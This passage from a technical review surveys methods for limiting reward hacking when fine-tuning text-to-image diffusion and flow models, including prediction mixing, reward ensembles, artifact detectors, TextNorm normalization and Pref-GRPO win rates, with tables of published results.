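Sorokin and colleagues conclude that AIG sacrifices image quality, whereas participants in the earlier study preferred the quality of AIG's images to that of an undefended model's. The two studies used different training methods and judges. Learned preference scores may also be higher for the exaggerated style that reward training produces, which would lower AIG's scores because AIG weakens that style. Sorokin and colleagues tested AIG only at a setting chosen to match ImageReFL's diversity, so a better schedule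 might narrow the gap.

The ImageReFL paper also includes a user study with 20 participants and 4,800 votes. ImageReFL beat plain ReFL on diversity, with win rates of 69% to 77%, and on match to the prompt, with 52% to 71%. It won on attractiveness in three of four settings but got only 46% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the HPSv2.1 reward. The published win rates cover only the comparison with plain ReFL, and none of these experiments included LoRA scaling or a KL penalty.

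### Evidence from flow-matching models

All of these tests used older diffusion models. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of LoRA scaling or weight averaging as a defence for flow-matching models. The closest experiment mixes the two models' predictions instead of their weights. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, use the same mixture at every step:

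v = (1 − w) · v_base + w · v_tuned

Mixing the two models' predictions, with weight w on the fine-tuned model and 1 − w on the base model, gives nearly the same result as a LoRA scale of w if the learned change is small, because the network's predictions then vary almost linearly with its weights. For larger changes the results can differ. Mixing predictions also takes two network evaluations per step.

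Jin and colleagues relate w to the KL coefficient. Suppose that training with coefficient β has reached the tilted distribution p* described earlier. Mixing the predictions then aims at

p_base^(1−w) · (p*)^w ∝ p_base · exp( w · r/β )

which is the tilted distribution for a coefficient of β/w. In the earlier example with ordinary images, excellent images and exploits, training at β = 0.1 left 5% exploits and 65% excellent images. Setting w = 0.5 has the effect of β = 0.2, which cuts exploits to about 1% but also cuts excellent images to 33%.

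A user could therefore train once and try other KL strengths afterwards. *Diffusion Blend* (2025) and *DeRaDiff* (2026) develop this idea for diffusion models. *Diffusion Blend* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 once on ImageReward with a KL penalty. Its mixtures for other KL strengths had average rewards close to those of models retrained at each strength. *DeRaDiff* presents mixing as a replacement for a sweep over β that takes less compute.

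The equivalence is only approximate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that sampling with mixed predictions does not exactly reproduce the intended distribution, that training may not reach its optimum, and that GRPO has a different optimum in any case. The formula also gives no equivalent coefficient for a model trained without a KL penalty.

They tested the mixture on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after GRPO training on OCR. The two columns of shares give each change as a share of the change at w = 1.

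| w | OCR accuracy | Share of OCR gain | Aesthetic score | Share of aesthetic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 0.543 | 0% | 5.40 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 71% | 5.28 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.838 | 86% | 5.25 | 75% |
| 1 (tuned) | 0.886 | 100% | 5.20 | 100% |
| 1.6 | 0.910 | 107% | 5.13 | 135% |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 113% | 5.00 | 200% |

The OCR gains at w = 0.4 and 0.6 are close to the 64% and 84% that the bowl predicts for LoRA scaling. But the proof requires the tuned model to be at the bottom of the bowl, and it was not, because accuracy kept rising beyond w = 1. The aesthetic loss also shrank more slowly than the square of w as w was lowered. Lowering w to 0.6 gave up 14% of the OCR gain and recovered 25% of the aesthetic loss, which is a useful but modest trade.

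Values above 1 correspond to a weaker KL penalty, which is the opposite of a defence. Going from 1 to 2.8 raised OCR accuracy by only 0.044 and lowered the aesthetic score by 0.20, as much as the original training had. Jin and colleagues did not measure diversity, so it is unclear whether a constant mixture restores variety in flow-matching models.

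## Reward ensembles

Most of the defences covered so far leave the reward unchanged and limit how closely the generator follows it. A reward ensemble changes the reward itself by combining several reward models, so that an image that exploits one of them gains less. The term covers combinations that work in quite different ways.

A weighted sum of different rewards combines scores for separate qualities, such as legible text and beauty. If an aesthetic score is added to the OCR reward, a correct word on grey static scores lower than the same word in an attractive image. Disagreement between the two scores is common and doesn't indicate an error, since a beautiful picture can contain a misspelt word.

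Averaging similar reward models, such as five networks trained on the same human preferences, combines several estimates of the same quality. If these estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, and averaging cancels part of the errors.

A conservative score goes further and lowers the reward when similar models disagree. The worst-case version uses the lowest score, and the disagreement-penalized version subtracts a multiple of the variance:

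R_worst = minᵢ Rᵢ

R_penalized = average of Rᵢ − λ · variance of Rᵢ

### The origin in language models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to test these scores as a defence against overoptimization in language models. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a much larger "gold" model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done. In half of their experiments they mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

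Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers per prompt did not cause overoptimization with either conservative score, but it did with the plain average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative scores only reduced overoptimization, but adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly.

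In image generation, TextNorm, a reward normalization method by Kim and colleagues, includes a variance-penalized ensemble. GARDO, by He and colleagues, uses disagreement between rewards to choose which images receive a KL penalty.

### Shared errors

A made-up example shows what each kind of ensemble can correct. Three models estimate the quality of five images, and λ is 0.5.

| Image | True quality | Three scores | Average | Minimum | Average − 0.5 · variance |
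|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Excellent, but one model underrates it | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Bad, but one model overrates it | 0.3 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Bad, but one model greatly overrates it | 0.3 | 2.0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Bad, but all three overrate it | 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

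Averaging ranks the third image below the good one but fails on the fourth, where a single error is large enough to outweigh two correct scores. Both conservative scores handle the fourth image, though the minimum also ranks the excellent image below the good one. All three methods rank the last image first. The models all give it the same score, so the variance is zero and no penalty applies.

Real errors are usually somewhere between independent and identical. If each of n models has an error variance of s², and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

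s² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance by 80%. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 16%, and adding more models can't raise it above 20%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, investigated where such correlations come from. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The resulting 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about answers that optimization had selected, and disagreed more if they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles also worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. Even so, some errors appeared in every member. Models tuned for factuality wrote summaries that were too short,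 and models tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long.

Among image rewards, HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor share CLIP as their starting point.

Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that the minimum for a prompt can always come from the same reward model. Preference training teaches a model only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so all its scores for one prompt can be two points lower than another model's without being less accurate. They pulled the scores towards zero during training to prevent this, but still found the minimum worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. Image rewards would need a similar adjustment before taking the minimum, since HPS scores are around 0.3 and aesthetic scores around 5.

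### Combining a disagreement penalty with a KL penalty

*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) subtracts an uncertainty penalty g from the reward and keeps the KL penalty as well. The optimum is again a tilted distribution:

p*(x₀) = p_ref(x₀) · exp( [ r(x₀) − g(x₀) ] / β ) / Z

In the earlier example with ordinary images, excellent images and exploits, 35% of the images at β = 0.05 were exploits. If disagreement between reward models lowered the score of exploits by 0.3 without changing the other scores, the share of exploits would fall to 0.1% and excellent images would make up 98%. A KL penalty alone cannot produce this mixture at any β. But if all the reward models overrate the exploits equally, disagreement does not lower their score (g = 0) and their share stays at 35%.

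The KL penalty remains necessary because the uncertainty penalty makes no use of the pretrained generator, and so does not reliably prevent invalid outputs.

### Faults that appear under every reward

The most detailed evidence on shared errors in image rewards comes from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator that produces an image as a sequence of tokens and has no denoising steps. Their findings therefore apply more to the rewards, which score only the finished image, than to diffusion training.

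The one-billion-parameter version was trained for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards. Grounding DINO is an object detector, and ORM is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

| Training reward | Effect on other scores | Typical look |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Aesthetic score rose, while measures of object and prompt accuracy fell | Vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours |
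| Grounding DINO | Preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | Preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Steadier, moderate gains | Still saturated and unrealistic |

The HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The combined run was more stable, but Hong and colleagues found that it mostly optimized the HPS part of the reward, which would explain the saturated colours.

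Distorted and duplicated structures appeared under all four rewards. Examples include misshapen tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether rewards can detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts. A tie counted as half a correct answer.

| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Damaged image scored higher | Accuracy |
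|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

HPS gave the clean image the higher score 53% of the time, which is within the range expected by chance for a sample of this size. The aesthetic score did worse than chance. Grounding DINO and ORM seldom scored the damaged image higher, but they gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs.

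These ties explain why combining HPS with Grounding DINO helps so little. When the detector scores two images equally, HPS alone determines which one training reinforces. Hong and colleagues also report scores for four example pairs. In all four, HPS scores the damaged image higher, Grounding DINO scores both images equally, and ORM either does the same or scores the damaged image higher. No sum of these rewards with positive weights could rank any of those pairs correctly.

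Hong and colleagues call the distortions reward hacking, but training may not have caused most of them. On WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the images, the pretrained model had a realism score of 0.36, and all four trained models scored higher, between 0.41 and 0.48. Training seems to have left an existing fault in place while improving other things. Reward hacking better describes the results for the larger, seven-billion-parameter model, whose realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 with HPS and to 0.52 with Grounding DINO. With both rewards together it rose to 0.57, so combining them did prevent some damage in that case.

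### Adding an artifact detector

The remedy that Hong and colleagues propose is a reward with different errors. ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, whether the image contains artifacts, and uses the probability of the answer "no":

R = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

The model's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. An automatic procedure starts from a plain question, collects images that the model gets wrong, uses a language model to generate better wordings, and keeps those that work best. About 200 labelled examples are enough. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

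ArtifactReward had an accuracy of 0.80 on the 202 pairs, though it had an advantage over the other rewards because Hong and colleagues had tuned it specifically for this task. They then added it to each training reward. The table gives WISE scores for the smaller model. T2I-R1 is an existing training recipe that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a visual question-answering model.

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetic | Aesthetic with ArtifactReward |
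|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Realism rose in every row. The four rewards of T2I-R1 had reached about the same realism as ORM alone, so adding one reward aimed at realism improved it more than combining several rewards that shared the same weakness. The aesthetic score fell in the three rows that include HPS, probably because the images lost some of their exaggerated colour.

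A second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned language models as judges, shows a smaller benefit. For HPS with Grounding DINO, the score for clarity, authenticity and beauty rose only from 0.448 to 0.449. Both benchmarks rely on automatic judges. With longer training, the diffusion model could also learn to exploit a detector that is wrong about one pair in five.

### Several rewards in diffusion training

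The evidence on weighted sums is mixed for diffusion and flow models. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports results from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with and without HPS as a second reward. With GenEval alone, the model drew the right objects but often left out the background. With HPS added, it still drew the right objects, the scenes were richer again, and reward hacking began later.

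Adding a second reward lowers the score on the first. Another experiment in the same paper compared 300 iterations of training on GenEval alone with 300 on GenEval, CLIP and HPSv2.1, weighted equally. GRPO reached a GenEval score of 0.96 with one reward and 0.77 with three. The paper's own method, which estimates each reward separately during denoising, reached 0.98 and 0.92. Part of this drop may come from the prompts, because the three-reward runs drew only a third of theirs from the GenEval set.

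He and colleagues saw the slower OCR learning mentioned earlier when they trained on

0.8 · OCR + 0.1 · aesthetic score + 0.1 · ImageReward

The size of the weights can be misleading about how much each reward matters. One wrong letter in a ten-letter word lowers this sum by 0.08. If the aesthetic score keeps its usual scale from 1 to 10, a difference of 0.8 points offsets the mistake, so an image with worse text can get the higher advantage. He and colleagues use the result to make an argument about training speed, but it doesn't show whether the three-reward model would have had better images at the same OCR reward.

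Passaro and colleagues compared two DiffusionNFT models at nearly equal reward, one trained on GenEval alone and the other on several rewards. They used the Fréchet distance and DreamSim diversity measures described earlier. Each cell gives the result on GenEval prompts first and on DrawBench second.

| Model | GenEval | Fréchet distance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.63 | – | 0.302 / 0.274 |
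| DiffusionNFT, GenEval only | 0.95 | 144 / 159 | 0.109 / 0.143 |
| DiffusionNFT, several rewards | 0.94 | 145 / 175 | 0.102 / 0.106 |

The model trained on several rewards drifted and collapsed about as much as the model trained on GenEval alone when tested on GenEval prompts, and more on DrawBench prompts. It also took about ten times as long to train, and the additional rewards may have changed its behaviour on prompts that GenEval training would have affected less. Each result comes from a single checkpoint, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the extra rewards protected diversity.

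The lemma from Jena and colleagues predicts this, since a weighted sum, an average and a minimum all score images one at a time. An ensemble can change which image scores highest, but it does not remove the incentive to keep generating that image.

### Updating the reward model

Another way to address shared errors is to train the reward model on the kind of images that reward training produces. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends HPSv3 in this way. In the first stage, people compared images from Qwen-Image, a recent generator, and judged prompt match and visual quality separately, which gave 212,000 labelled pairs. Visual quality included anatomy and physical plausibility, and other rewards miss faults in both. The second stage added unlabelled images from several generators and from checkpoints saved while SDXL and FLUX.1-dev were training on a reward. The reward model takes the current training step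 as an extra input, so its scores change during a run although its weights do not.

The second stage is weaker protection than it appears. Nobody labelled the checkpoint images, so training on them cannot correct an artifact that the model already scores too highly. The stage is mainly meant to spread out the scores within a group, based on evidence that reward models give more varied scores to familiar kinds of images. During reward training, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while HPSv3++'s rose from 1.23 to 2.67. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a wider spread has no effect unless the ranking or the relative gaps between images also improve.

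The reward model's developers compared the two versions by training three generators for 500 steps. They used GenEval as a held-out reward and measured it on 500 sampled prompts, so the values are comparable only with each other.

| Generator | Training reward | GenEval at start | Best | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.825 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3++ | 0.870 | 0.908 | 0.903 |
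| SDXL | HPSv3 | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.803 |
| SDXL | HPSv3++ | 0.869 | 0.873 | 0.831 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 0.947 | 0.976 | 0.968 |

HPSv3++ prevented the decline on FLUX.1-dev and reduced it on SDXL. But CLIP scores on FLUX.1-dev fell further with HPSv3++ (from 0.271 to 0.246) than with HPSv3 (to 0.263). In a user study with 100 prompts, 12 annotators chose images from the Qwen-Image model trained on HPSv3++ in 77.5% of comparisons. The paper acknowledges that both rewards become prone to hacking under aggressive training settings, and that the visible differences shrink under milder ones.

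*CoRe* (Su, Han et al., 2026) retrains the reward model while fine-tuning a video generator. The reward model scores noisy latents directly. When it was frozen, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of how much the videos move fell from 68 to 28. CoRe therefore updates the reward model ten times before each generator update, using new samples every time. The reward model learns to score good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones. Without the poor real videos, it might learn only to tell real videos from generated ones.

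Updating alone did not prevent collapse. In one run without further protection, the average quality score fell from 82.0 to 71.9 between steps 350 and 450, and the videos almost stopped moving. The full method also pulls the generator's features towards those of good real videos and keeps training the generator with the ordinary flow-matching loss. This method reached an average of 84.1 after 600 steps, up from 81.4 for the pretrained model. Most of that gain came from more movement, while the score for image quality dropped from 67.9 to 64.4.

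## Confidence-aware reward normalization

TextNorm, a method from Kim and colleagues, corrects an existing reward model without retraining it on new data, by scoring each image against several prompts. Suppose a generator receives the prompt "a photo of two dogs" and produces an image of three. The image may still score well because it shows dogs. If it scores just as well on "a photo of three dogs", the first score is weak evidence that the number of dogs is right. TextNorm treats such similar scores as a sign of low confidence and lowers the reward.

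Let c be the prompt, and let c₁ to c_m be similar prompts with different meanings. The normalized reward of image x₀ is

r_norm(x₀, c) = exp( r(x₀, c)/τ ) / [ exp( r(x₀, c)/τ ) + Σⱼ exp( r(x₀, cⱼ)/τ ) ]

This is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. TextNorm keeps the true prompt's share. The shares are nearly equal when the temperature τ is high, while the highest-scoring prompt has a share close to 1 when τ is low.

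The table works through two images at τ = 0.5.

| Image | Score on its prompt | Scores on two contrasting prompts | Exponentials | Normalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0 | 11.0, 9.0, 7.4 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2, 0.1 | 6.0, 1.5, 1.2 | 0.69 |

The original reward ranks A first, but the normalized reward ranks B first because A fits the wrong prompts almost as well as the right one.

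The formula also removes some of a reward model's biases. Suppose the score is r(x₀, c) = m(x₀, c) + q(x₀), where m measures the match with the prompt and q depends on the image alone. The factor exp(q/τ) then appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes biases of this kind: HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. If a purple tint raises an image's score equally on every prompt, it doesn't change the TextNorm score. Real reward models don't separate exactly into these two parts, so the cancellation is only approximate.

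### Contrasting prompts

An exact calculation would have to include every prompt with a different meaning. Kim and colleagues assume that prompts unlike the original in both wording and meaning score too low to matter, so they use only close variants. For a simple prompt such as "three deer", a rule can substitute other numbers. For more complicated prompts, GPT-4 writes the variants, guided by examples of common generator mistakes with features such as colours, counts and positions. One variant of "A blue bird and a brown bear" has a blue bear and no bird.

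Some variants also describe a correct image. For example, the variants of "An umbrella on top of a spoon" include "A spoon". If a reward model scored such incomplete descriptions as highly as the full prompt, TextNorm would penalize correct images. ImageReward avoided this in at least one case, scoring an image at 1.75 on "a deer and an orange" and −0.03 on "a deer". A second image scored 0.38 and 1.10 on the same prompts, which suggests that its orange was missing or hard to see. With the four variants that Kim and colleagues list for the deer-and-orange prompt and a temperature of 0.5, the normalized reward is 0.50 for the first image and 0.15 for the second.

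PickScore barely separates these two images, scoring them 0.232 and 0.228 on the true prompt. Its scores on the variants differ by only a few hundredths. At a temperature of τ = 0.5, both normalized rewards would be about 0.20, which is what five equal scores would give. Lowering τ to 0.01 gives 0.31 for each. The temperature therefore has to suit the scale of the reward model's scores, but even then normalization cannot distinguish images that the model itself doesn't distinguish.

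### The ensemble versions

Kim and colleagues normalize the outputs of the two reward models to between 0 and 1 before combining them, which avoids the mismatch of scales that complicates other ensembles. One version averages the two rewards, and the other also subtracts λ times their variance, as in the disagreement-penalized ensembles described earlier.

They used the average for prompts that combine two objects and the penalized version for all others, so their results don't show which works better.

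### The TIA2 benchmark

Kim and colleagues built TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment) to test rewards against human judgment. It contains 550 prompts and 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 for each prompt. Three annotators labelled each image good or bad according to whether it matched its prompt, and considered image quality only where it was poor enough to affect the match. By majority vote, they labelled 42% of the images good.

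The three prompt sets contain 100 varied prompts from existing collections, 150 that ask for one to six objects of a single kind, and 300 that pair two kinds of object.

The table gives AUROC and average precision at 5 for each set. AUROC is the probability that a good image scores higher than a bad one for the same prompt, so 0.5 is chance. Average precision at 5 measures how well the five highest-scoring images agree with the human labels. It is more directly relevant to training, which reinforces high-scoring images.

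| Reward | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 / 0.674 | 0.595 / 0.622 | 0.717 / 0.737 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 / 0.755 | 0.657 / 0.611 | 0.774 / 0.785 |
| PickScore | 0.747 / 0.779 | 0.731 / 0.711 | 0.785 / 0.848 |
| TextNorm with ensemble | 0.788 / 0.841 | 0.807 / 0.877 | 0.844 / 0.944 |

TextNorm did best in every column, and the gain was largest for counting, where the contrasting prompts directly test for the likely mistake. These results are averages, and individual prompts varied widely. For six airplanes, AUROC rose from 0.33 with PickScore to 0.98 with TextNorm, but for one automobile it fell from 1.00 to 0.08. Values this extreme can arise when almost all the images for a prompt have the same label, so one or two images determine the result.

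### Normalization or ensemble?

An ablation separates the two ingredients. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, gives more weight than AUROC to bad images with high scores.

| Reward | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore alone | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| PickScore, normalized with random prompts | 0.641 | 0.540 |
| PickScore, normalized with contrasting prompts | 0.780 | 0.704 |
| Normalized ensemble with ImageReward | 0.822 | 0.752 |

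Normalization raised AUROC by 0.016 and the ensemble added another 0.042, so most of the improvement came with the second reward model. The two gains in AUPRC were closer, at 0.035 and 0.048. Kim and colleagues did not test the ensemble without normalization, so some of its gain might have come from simply averaging PickScore and ImageReward.

Normalizing with random prompts made PickScore perform worse than no normalization. How well a picture of deer matches an unrelated prompt doesn't depend on the number of deer in it, so the terms these prompts add to the denominator are mostly noise. The terms may be small, but they can still change the order of the images, which is all that AUROC depends on.

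### Results after selection and fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues first tested the rewards without any training, using them to pick the best images from 16, 64 or 256 candidates. When annotators compared how well the picks matched the prompt, TextNorm won two to three times as often as it lost to ImageReward and PickScore, with similar or slightly lower image quality. With BLIP-2, another model that scores images against text, the picks got worse as the pool grew, because larger pools contained more bad images with high scores.

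They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with LoRA on 30 of the benchmark's prompts, in two ways:

- In supervised tuning, the pretrained model made 100 images per prompt, and training imitated the ten with the highest reward, weighted by that reward.
- In reinforcement learning, DDPO trained on newly generated images for up to 500 epochs.

Three annotators compared 60 sets of four images from each model tuned with TextNorm against sets from the untuned model and from models tuned on ImageReward or PickScore. After supervised tuning, they preferred TextNorm's images for matching the prompt about twice as often as they preferred the alternatives, and rated image quality as similar or slightly better. After reinforcement learning, TextNorm's advantage in matching the prompt was larger, but its image quality was worse than that of the alternatives.

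These experiments are small. Kim and colleagues tuned TextNorm's temperature and variance penalty on the same benchmark that they took the 30 prompts from, although they describe the tuning as light. Part of the gain may come from the reward-based choice of checkpoint described earlier. They used the ensemble version throughout, so the fine-tuning runs don't separate the effect of normalization from that of ensembling.

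The supervised runs also included a KL penalty. Kim and colleagues tried coefficients of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and kept the one that gave the most improvement, so TextNorm was combined with a second defence unless the chosen coefficient was 0. Their formula for reinforcement learning includes a similar penalty, but their list of settings gives no coefficient for it.

### Why prompt match doesn't protect realism or diversity

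Kim and colleagues suspect that image quality fell because TIA2's annotators had judged images mainly by how well they matched the prompt, and reinforcement learning optimized more strongly for that match. The formula may be another reason, because the cancellation that removes a bias towards purple also removes any general preference for realistic images.

Suppose a sharp photograph of two dogs scores 1.2 on its prompt and 0.4 on "three dogs", while a blurred copy scores 0.7 and −0.1. The original reward is 0.5 higher for the sharp version. After normalization at τ = 0.5, both versions get 0.83, because blur lowered the scores on both prompts equally. The normalized reward therefore gives no incentive to keep the picture sharp during training.

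TextNorm doesn't prevent diversity loss either, because it scores each image separately, so the lemma from Jena and colleagues applies to it. The upper limit of 1 helps a little, because once several images have rewards of 0.99, dropping all but the best can gain at most 0.01. But DDPO and GRPO normalize rewards, which can magnify even that gain.

Tests on an older base model may also overstate how useful a reward for prompt match is for newer models. According to *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation* (2025), rewards such as ImageReward and PickScore tend to score a basic picture that covers the prompt higher than a richer one with details the prompt doesn't mention. Such rewards may improve Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, which often miss parts of a prompt, but they may push Stable Diffusion 3.5 towards sparse images.

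*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores preference, faithfulness to the prompt and specific constraints separately. Before combining the scores, it subtracts each one's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that no score dominates merely because its numbers are larger. It also adds a veto against reward hacking.

### Contrast applied to realism and to denoising errors

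Contrasting prompts can protect realism if they differ in realism. Shen and colleagues score each image twice with HPSv2.1, once with a wanted quality such as "realistic" added to the prompt (r₁) and once with an unwanted quality added (r₂), and use the difference, r₁ − r₂, as the reward. With a single contrasting prompt, TextNorm's reward is 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/τ)), which increases with r₁ − r₂. The two methods therefore rank images in the same order, though their training signals differ.

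After FLUX.1-dev was trained with reward gradients, annotators rated its images for 500 prompts. They judged the realism of 38.9% of the images excellent, compared with 8.2% for the untuned model. The same training algorithm with the ordinary HPSv2.1 reward achieved only 5.9%. The contrast accounts for most of this difference, although the full method also applies the reward and the penalty at different denoising steps. The ordinary HPSv2.1 score stayed at its starting value of 0.289, so the model improved without raising the score whose optimization usually leads to reward hacking.

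The method works only if the reward model recognizes the added words. "Cyberpunk", which is rare in HPSv2's training data, produced grid-like artifacts.

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, apply the idea without any reward model. They add noise to a finished image and measure the generator's error in predicting that noise, first without the prompt and then with it:

D = ln(error without the prompt) − ln(error with the prompt)

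D is large if the prompt helps the generator reconstruct the picture. An earlier method rewarded low denoising error given the prompt, but simple images are easy to denoise whatever the prompt is. When Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with that reward, its images became simpler and its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.47. The ratio cancels much of the effect of simplicity, just as TextNorm cancels q.

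Training on D, with a KL penalty, raised GenEval to 0.71, OCR from 0.63 to 0.70 and ImageReward from 0.91 to 1.09. These gains are modest compared with *Flow-GRPO*, which reaches 0.92 on OCR by training on OCR directly. D is also noisy. Given a better and a worse image for the same prompt, it ranked them correctly 60% of the time on GenEval and 63% on OCR.

A random prompt worked about as well for the contrast as an empty one, unlike in TextNorm. This is likely because the second error only has to measure how hard the image is to denoise, whereas TextNorm's contrasting prompts have to test for particular mistakes.

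### Win rates in place of scores

Improving the reward does not stop GRPO from amplifying near-equal scores, as described earlier. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the resulting advantages illusory and consider them a root cause of reward hacking. Instead of leaving out the division by the standard deviation, they replace the scores with win rates. A vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of images in a group of G, and each image's reward is

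wᵢ = (number of images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

GRPO then normalizes the win rates in the usual way.

A made-up example shows what this changes. It assumes that the comparisons agree with the order of the scores.

| Scores in the group | Advantages from scores | Advantages from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.90 | −0.64, −0.58, −0.52, 1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

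In the first group, win rates make no difference, and the small gaps still produce large advantages. In the second, win rates reduce the influence of the outlier, which could be an exploit, but the outlier still gets the most reinforcement. For near-equal images, win rates help only if comparing two images directly is more reliable than taking the difference between their separate scores.

Wang and colleagues argue that comparing two images is easier for a model than scoring each alone, as it often is for people. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) supports this for generated driving scenes, where a model given two samples together predicted preferences more accurately than one that scored each alone. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) found that a reward model trained on absolute human scores gave better images than one trained on preferences between pairs. But that result concerns how a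 reward model is trained and doesn't test win rates.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on several rewards that don't use win rates and two that do. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade how well images match their prompts. UnifiedReward scores one image at a time.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
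| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO did best on every measure. The fifth row isolates the effect of win rates, because it uses the same reward model as the row above. Converting the scores into win rates added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench. Switching to a better judge that makes direct comparisons added another 5.1, so the judge mattered much more than the win rates for prompt match.

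Win rates seem to have mattered more for artifacts. Training on UnifiedReward scores gradually made the images unnaturally dark, and converting the same scores into win rates greatly reduced this, though the evidence is a set of example images. The held-out scores are a poor measure of artifacts, since the HPSv2 model scored above the pretrained model on both ImageReward and the aesthetic score even though its images became severely over-saturated.

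The method tolerates some random error. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the UniGenBench score fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still above every run without direct comparisons. The experiment doesn't test for a consistent bias, such as a preference for dark images, which would not cancel over many comparisons as random errors partly do.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. With groups of 8 images, computing rewards from comparisons took 7 seconds per training step, while single-image scores took 3. With groups of 16, it took 22 seconds instead of 5. *Think Before You Score* (2026) favours single-image scores in training for this reason. Comparing each image with only a few others would be faster, but its reward would then depend on which ones were chosen.

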